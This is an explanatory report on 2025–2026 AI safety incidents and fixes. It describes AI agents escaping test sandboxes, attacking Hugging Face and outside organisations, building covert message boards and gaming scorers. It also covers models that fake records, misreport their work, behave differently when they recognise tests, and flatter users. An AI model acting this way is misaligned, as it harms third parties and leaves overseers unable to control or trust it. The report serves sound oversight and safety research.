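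OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general during Astra's training, but it had not built training exercises that imitated this test. It wrote two other tests after the training had ended. In one, an error message or other warning blocked the way, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, a safety reviewer had refused an action, and Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's better behaviour therefore carried over to situations outside its training, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of the company's many changes produced it.

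The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested Astra in a related situation, using simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects unrelated to the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI had greatly reduced a dangerous behaviour in its own tests, but AISI found a version of it in this other setting before the model's release.

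### Whether a repair survives further training

Developers usually keep training a model after repairing it, often using reinforcement learning to add new skills. Later models may inherit both the repair and whatever has weakened it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied a method for making good behaviour last. After ordinary pretraining, the developer trains the model on many documents that describe how it should behave, hoping that these principles will guide what it learns later. The researchers used an invented world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained one model on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about a charter that put fairness ahead of profit.

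The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one. When they gave it cases where the two differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

In conversation, the version that had mostly abandoned the charter could still recite it and endorsed it about as often as the other version did. A developer that tested a model by asking about its values would miss the change.

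The type of training also mattered. In another model, the charter documents had a clear effect after training on examples, but a much smaller one after one form of reinforcement learning on the same task. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods probably differ from those of frontier companies, and they cite earlier work in which some effects survived reinforcement learning. But the conflict in their experiment is realistic, since a scoring system that sometimes rewards cheating supplies this kind of contrary example.

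A much smaller simulation suggests that rehearsing earlier training can protect a repair. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simple artificial learners first learned to follow a rule, then trained in a setting that favoured completing the task. Without rehearsal, their chance of breaking the rule rose from under 1% to over 99%, usually after they had met each situation fewer than five times. Learners that kept rehearsing the earlier experience broke the rule at most once in 10,000 choices.

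The order of training mattered too. When some learners trained on the task first, they still broke the rule about 10% of the time after ten times as much training in good conduct. These learners are far simpler than language models, so the figures do not apply to language models. But the result supports continuing safety training while models learn new skills instead of adding it at the end.

Early safety training can also protect a model more directly. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces, so if a model rarely misbehaves, there is little misbehaviour to strengthen. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports evidence for this protective effect, but finds that safety training can reduce or increase harmful misalignment depending on the design of the training task.

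*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares agents that had to work within limits on their use of a service. The original model broke the limits in 27.1% of attempts. Training for task success alone raised the rate to 75.0%, while training that also rewarded safe conduct lowered it to 8.3%. Adding safety training to an agent that had already learned to break the limits only partly reversed the damage.

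When limits applied, the safer agent completed less work, scoring 0.689 against 0.908 for the agent trained only for success. When the agents had permission to use the service more freely, the scores were 0.965 and 0.999. Most of the gap under the limits was probably work that the other agent completed by breaking the rules. A company that compared only the amount of work completed would conclude that the repair had made its agent worse.

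### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

A narrow fault can also spread into broad misbehaviour during training, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with flawed scoring. The models learned to cheat, and then began to do things that the training had never rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises these as sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious people and reasoning about harmful goals.

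Models that learn to cheat in training can begin to misbehave more broadly. Developers can prevent this by fixing the scoring so that cheating earns no reward, but they would have to find every flaw first. Anthropic also tried ordinary safety training, but some misalignment remained, appearing only in certain contexts. The most reliable fix was surprisingly simple, and involved telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise. The models still cheated, but the broader misbehaviour did not follow.

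This method, called inoculation prompting, probably works because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to be a system that breaks rules. Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

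An AISI team, Golechha, Black and Bloom, also used open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) but got a different result. Jose and Stastny report that the team found no measurable benefit from the instruction. A company therefore still has to test a repair on its own model, even if the repair has worked on another.

Jose and Stastny also asked whether a developer could give the protection in advance. This would help if somebody else were to train the model further, or if the developer could not supervise every later stage. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, and kept doing so when the researchers argued against it.

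The model then went through the same flawed coding exercises and became more misaligned than models without advance protection. Its scores across four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five unprotected runs. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour instead of breaking it as intended. The model had held the new belief by every measure they tried, but they still could not predict how it would behave after more training.

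A repair that passes the usual tests may still leave the fault in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The harmless recipes confined the fault to prompts on one subject, so the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When somebody said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, including some that had nothing to do with food.

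Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The rate rose to 25% when they asked for answers in the form of code. Training a model on up to 10,000 good conversations after the bad examples did not remove the problem either.

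After inoculation prompting, an instruction that resembled the one from training could also bring the misbehaviour back, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train their products. Dubiński and colleagues think these repairs are still worth using, because they usually reduce misbehaviour even when the trigger is present. But to confirm a repair, a developer has to test the model in settings that resemble the bad training, and may not know which settings those are.

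### What a test is worth when the model recognises it

All these experiments judge a repair by testing the model afterwards, so evaluation awareness weakens their results. If testers run 1,000 tests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If the model recognised half of the tests, only the other 500 are informative and the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognised 990, the limit is about 26%.

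This calculation is generous, because it assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use. The situations that worry developers most, such as an easy chance to steal something without being observed, are also the most likely to look staged.

Nobody knows exactly how many tests a model recognises. Testers usually count how often the model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days to examine a nearly final version of Astra. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at the same high setting.

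Astra otherwise behaved much better than its predecessor in these tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had so little time to test it.

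OpenAI tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise as tests by basing them on real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept the earlier part of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn in a simulated environment. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When another AI model had to pick the real record over Astra's simulated one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

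Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Even after OpenAI removed every case in which either model did so, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags. That is fairly good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI relied on the models' written reasoning to detect both the misbehaviour and the models' recognition that they were being tested.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, partly because its reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Training a model against a detector can teach it to hide a behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's reasoning, and is still investigating why that reasoning is less revealing.

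Test results can also look too alarming if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often wrote that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If it attacked outside projects only when it had correctly judged them to be fake, the results would be weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before doing things they had no permission to do, so a model that attacks only what it believes is fake could still harm real systems.

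OpenAI warns that if the next generations of models become harder to monitor at the same rate, it will soon have much less confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Running more tests of the same kind would not make up for this. Apollo could have run many more on Astra in three weeks than in three days, but the model would probably have recognised about half of those too. Extra time would be more useful for building tests that a model can't tell from ordinary work, and for finding ways to check its behaviour that don't depend on what it writes about itself.

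## How long real mistakes took to notice and correct

Real incidents show how long developers take to notice and correct a fault that nobody knew about, whereas experiments start with a known fault. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates to measure some of these delays.

### The incidents in dates

In the table below, the first effect is the day a fault first reached users or other people's computers. Detection is the day the developer understood what had happened, and containment is the day it stopped the model or the tests. All dates are in 2026 except those for the first incident, and a dash marks a missing date.

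| Incident | First effect | Detection | Containment | Disclosure | Checked fix | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (OpenAI, 2025) | 24 April | 27 April | 27–29 April | 29 April | 29 April (old version restored) | Advice users had already received |
| Long-running model's public post (OpenAI) | — | — | — | 20 July | Some weeks before 20 July | Others had used the leaked technique |
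| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20–29 July | 21 July | Partial | Agents had copied private code |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | — | — | 10 September, to the government | — | — |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | April (earliest) | 24 July | 23 July | 30 July | Partial | Agents had taken data and deleted records |
| A fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | 23 July | After 31 August | Partial | — |
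| Training run's outside contact (OpenAI) | 20 September | — | — | By 25 September | — | — |

The next table gives the intervals in days. Anthropic dates its break-ins only by month, so some entries are ranges. OpenAI did not say when its long-running model made the public post, so nobody outside the company can measure how long that correction took.

| Incident | First effect to detection | Detection to containment | First effect to disclosure |
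|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 | 0–2 | 5 |
| Hugging Face attack | 9 | 0–9 | 10 |
| Medicare portal | — | — | 84 |
| Anthropic's earliest April case | 85–114 | 0 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic's January case | 182–242 | 0 | At least 212 |
| September training run | — | — | At most 5 |

The result depends on which event is taken as the start. OpenAI's nine days start from the break-in at Hugging Face. The total would be 55 days if counted from 26 May, when agents in a separate OpenAI experiment used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, and 69 if counted from 12 May, when agents set up their first message board.

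Two of the incidents have few dates. An AI agent accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September. The developer may have known about the access for part of those 84 days. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past internet controls on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work.

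### A flattering chatbot, reversed in five days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April staff saw that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

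Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and a small group of trial users liked it. Neither check was likely to catch the sycophancy, because no release test measured it and people often like a model that agrees with them. The training had the same weakness as the user trial, because the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks made the model more agreeable.

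Some expert testers said before release that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were the first to notice the fault, so the three days in the table leave out any time between their doubts and the release.

Restoring the old version was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own systems and already knew how the old version behaved. Fixing the underlying problem took longer, and on 2 May the company was still adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many people could have acted on bad advice in those five days, and nobody knows how many did.

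### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which traces the agents' activity almost hour by hour, staff or monitoring tools detected signs of trouble three times before the break-in on 11 July.

Around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and found that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal software server, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used.

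Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents had regained internet access, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The repair had closed one route, but the models still tended to look for others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

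Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. That seems fair for 27 June, when the responders already understood much of what was happening. But OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, so outsiders can't tell whether this one should have stood out at the time.

The delay also affected training. The research model behind most of the attack trained while the message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs leading up to the incident. In one exercise, an agent was rewarded for copying an answer it was supposed to work out itself, which strengthened the behaviour. A fault that nobody corrected in May could therefore have become part of the model that attacked Hugging Face in July.

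Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym agents. On 20 July the responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response.

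Even after the alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find worrying behaviour. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials on the message board just under two hours after preparing their first successful attack. A pause within an hour of the alarm would have prevented this only if the alarm had come near the start.

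OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying this attack, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different one.

### What outside investigators could establish

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

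The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) had described them as searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate the answers themselves, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. A developer that relied on the first explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers, which would have done little to stop these agents.

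The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of these themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that OpenAI found had taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data, and Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more serious tampering.

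METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how OpenAI had handled the incident, or whether its planned repairs would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including checking whether the repairs address the root causes, could take weeks or months. So after 37 days, outsiders had a fairly good account of what the agents did, but little independent evidence about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

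### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and on 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three break-ins by 24 July. In each case, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told it had no internet access, but somebody had left access open by mistake, and Claude attacked real organisations.

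The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents, and on 30 July it was still trying to contact the third. US Representative Casar's office argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some support to that criticism. The company says it watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It names tests run by outside companies as the biggest gap in its monitoring.

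Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to break-ins, so a company that reviewed a random 1% of runs would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^6). If it reviewed 10%, the chance would be 47%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the break-in.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers use to install software. PyPI's automated checks removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

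In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a filter had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved four models, from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to a research model newer than Mythos 5. Three later models had broken into real systems before anyone at Anthropic knew about the first case.

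Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. For its later assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames the model's reckless pursuit of the task and biased reading of evidence. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

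The problem is only partly fixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet.

Anthropic's new monitoring includes monitors that can block an action as it happens, and these caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, like the model, accepted the argument that the model was in a simulation.

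A safeguard can also fail for a long time without any attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters meant to block help with biological weapons that did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a report on 14 August. A filter that is off raises no alarms, so a company has to check separately that each filter is running.

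### Why some corrections take days and others months

Developers corrected mistakes fastest when they still controlled everything the fault had affected. In February 2026, before Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, staff saw signs that the model was learning to game its training. It was writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Staff deleted three days of training, returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the exercises. The fault affected nobody outside the company.

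OpenAI could restore GPT-4o almost as easily. Millions of users were reading its answers, so complaints came quickly, and the company could replace the faulty version centrally.

During the break-ins, by contrast, no user was reading what the agents wrote. The evidence was in logs that nobody had examined closely, and some victims didn't know that anything had happened. Much work remained after the model was switched off. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message stores and began rebuilding the systems the agents had entered. Hugging Face had to replace stolen credentials, and OpenAI had to find out which other companies' services the agents had used. It took until 29 July to shut down the last known copy from the family of research models behind the attack.

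The long-running model's public post was less harmful but just as hard to take back. According to OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark, was among those who had already seen it. Opus used the leaked technique in its own record-setting entry and credited the post.

This pattern has exceptions. A milder change in GPT-4o's tone might have lasted for months, since no release test would have caught it, while PyPI removed Claude's malicious package within about an hour. The speed of a correction depends heavily on whether somebody who can stop the fault is watching where it appears. Somebody is usually watching a released chatbot's manner and able to correct it, but often nobody is watching an agent's actions on a stranger's computer or able to stop them.

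Developers usually stopped a serious problem within hours or a day of recognizing it. The longest measured delays came before developers recognized the problem. Anthropic took at least 85 days to detect its earliest April case, longer than the entire 80-day correction in the earlier invented example. Better detection would therefore probably save more time than faster repairs.

Detection alone would not have been enough, though. Expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o before its release, and OpenAI's responders had found the agents' message board two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company carried on both times. OpenAI's new rule addresses this by requiring staff to pause unless they can establish that an alarm is false. The rule will also stop some harmless work, so the company will have to keep accepting those delays when a deadline is close.

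### What incident records leave out

The average measured delay is probably too short, because it includes only incidents that people have already found. A list compiled in late 2026 can include an incident from July 2026 only if someone found it within a few months, so it leaves out any that take years to find.

Anthropic's two searches give a rough idea of how many break-ins it might have missed. The first found three, and the second found the same three and one more. If the searches were independent, a common way to estimate the total is to multiply their counts and divide by the overlap. This gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that together they missed none. But both searches relied on AI agents to read Anthropic's own records, so both could have missed a break-in that the agents misjudged or that left no record.

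The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic's cases from January and April came to light after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The cluster of incidents made public in the summer of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that models suddenly became more dangerous. A developer with no reported incidents may have safer models, or it may not have searched its records. Without a duty to report, companies also choose what to publish.

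Even good records may be a poor guide to stronger models. In their reasoning, OpenAI's agents openly discussed their attempts to deceive the scorer, which helped investigators reconstruct what had happened. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence in its four incidents, and each involved a single copy of the model pursuing the task it had been given. A more capable model that concealed its actions could take far longer to detect and do much more damage in the meantime.

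One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last. Nobody can test that prediction with the incidents so far, because people could still investigate and repair the damage after all of them. But the records show that developers missed serious incidents for months even when the models had left readable evidence.

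## Decisions to pause, delay or release

A developer that finds a fault must decide whether to continue while fixing it. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or stopped work at least ten times. They published enough about these decisions to compare what prompted them, how the companies used the time and the drawbacks of waiting.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training ended. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its main safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had less than a week. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers discovered some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

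Shorter tests may be just as good, because software now runs many of them and a model that differs little from the previous one should have fewer unexpected problems. But a one-week test would probably have missed any problems that took two months to find in GPT-4.

Companies still delayed some releases. Early in 2025, days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Amodei told staff to take the time they needed. The staff eventually concluded that the model was less risky than they had feared.

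In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indefinitely postponed the release of a model whose weights the company had planned to publish the following week. He wanted more safety tests because nobody can recall published weights. Earlier that day the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its own open model, Kimi K2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI released its model 25 days later.

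### Ten decisions in 2026

The table lists the ten main decisions of 2026, all of which the companies made themselves. A dash marks a date or length that is not public.

| Decision | What prompted it | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos to cyber-defence partners | Safeguards against cyber misuse not ready | February | June | About four months |
| OpenAI pauses RL on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack | After 20 July | — | Two weeks |
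| OpenAI holds back its largest RL run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | — | 28 August | — |
| Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests | Search for break-ins | 23 July | — | — |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | Break-ins during tests | — | — | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks new controls | Tests of hacking ability | 7 August | In stages | — |
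| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | A training run reached the internet | 20 September | 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the model's behaviour | 28 September (reported) | Never released | 50 days until its successor |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No incident | November | January at the earliest | At least six weeks |
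| Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models | Safeguards against misuse not ready | 30 November (announced) | Open | — |

### Holding Mythos back

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use it, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted stronger safeguards against cyberattacks before releasing the model more widely. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Four days earlier, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow down together but had not offered to pause alone.

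The hold restricted customer access, which doesn't protect against what a model does in the company's own tests. Claude Mythos 5 got into a real security company's database during a hacking exercise, not while a customer was using it.

Still, holding Mythos back probably gave defenders a head start, though of at most about eight months. In October, about eight months after it had its first Mythos-class models, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

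### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

On 20 July, the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart.

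OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs and tests continued, because OpenAI wanted evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended before it went ahead with the large run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

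OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and other internal systems, remove shared services that agents might exploit, and extend its monitoring. Its monitoring had previously focused on internal use and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all RL training and tests involving tools.

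Some safety research had to wait too. OpenAI required its strictest security for any work with Astra, and on 18 August many Astra projects were still paused because staff had not yet moved them to the new environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a pause is of little use if researchers can't study the model during it.

After stopping its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. According to Fortune (2026), the company built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape or exploit its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, months before it knew of any break-in.

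### Astra and the Critical threshold

A test result, not an incident, led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

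- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. In one test, Astra had found two unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and used them in an attack.

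OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, describes this as a change in the company's launch strategy. Most customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks, while a small group of testers got access for advanced security work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the launch to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, though Anthropic waited four months before general release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a limited launch would also give the company time to add computing capacity for such a large model.

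In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, while Sol refused 59%. But if an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 59% against Astra (1 − 0.915^10) and more than 99% against Sol. Other filters supplement the models' own refusals, so an attacker's real chances should be lower.

It is hard to know how much the delay contributed to Astra's better alignment. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running lines of research, some of which changed pretraining. Much of it would probably have happened without a pause.

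### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their internal use with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That fits a start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a misprint.

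The pause did not cover products already on sale. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added a section to its GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

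OpenAI had spent much of the summer isolating its research systems, but the agents still found these routes, so that work had left serious gaps. In September the company barred internet access for frontier training, a blunter measure that depends less on finding every flaw first.

OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring about easy escapes, but it doesn't rule out a route that a capable model could exploit with some effort.

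### The shelved model and its successor

While training was paused, OpenAI also gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authority or reporting its work to users.

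OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same series. On 17 November, 50 days after news of that decision, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because they have no comparable figures for the shelved model. In the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault close to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

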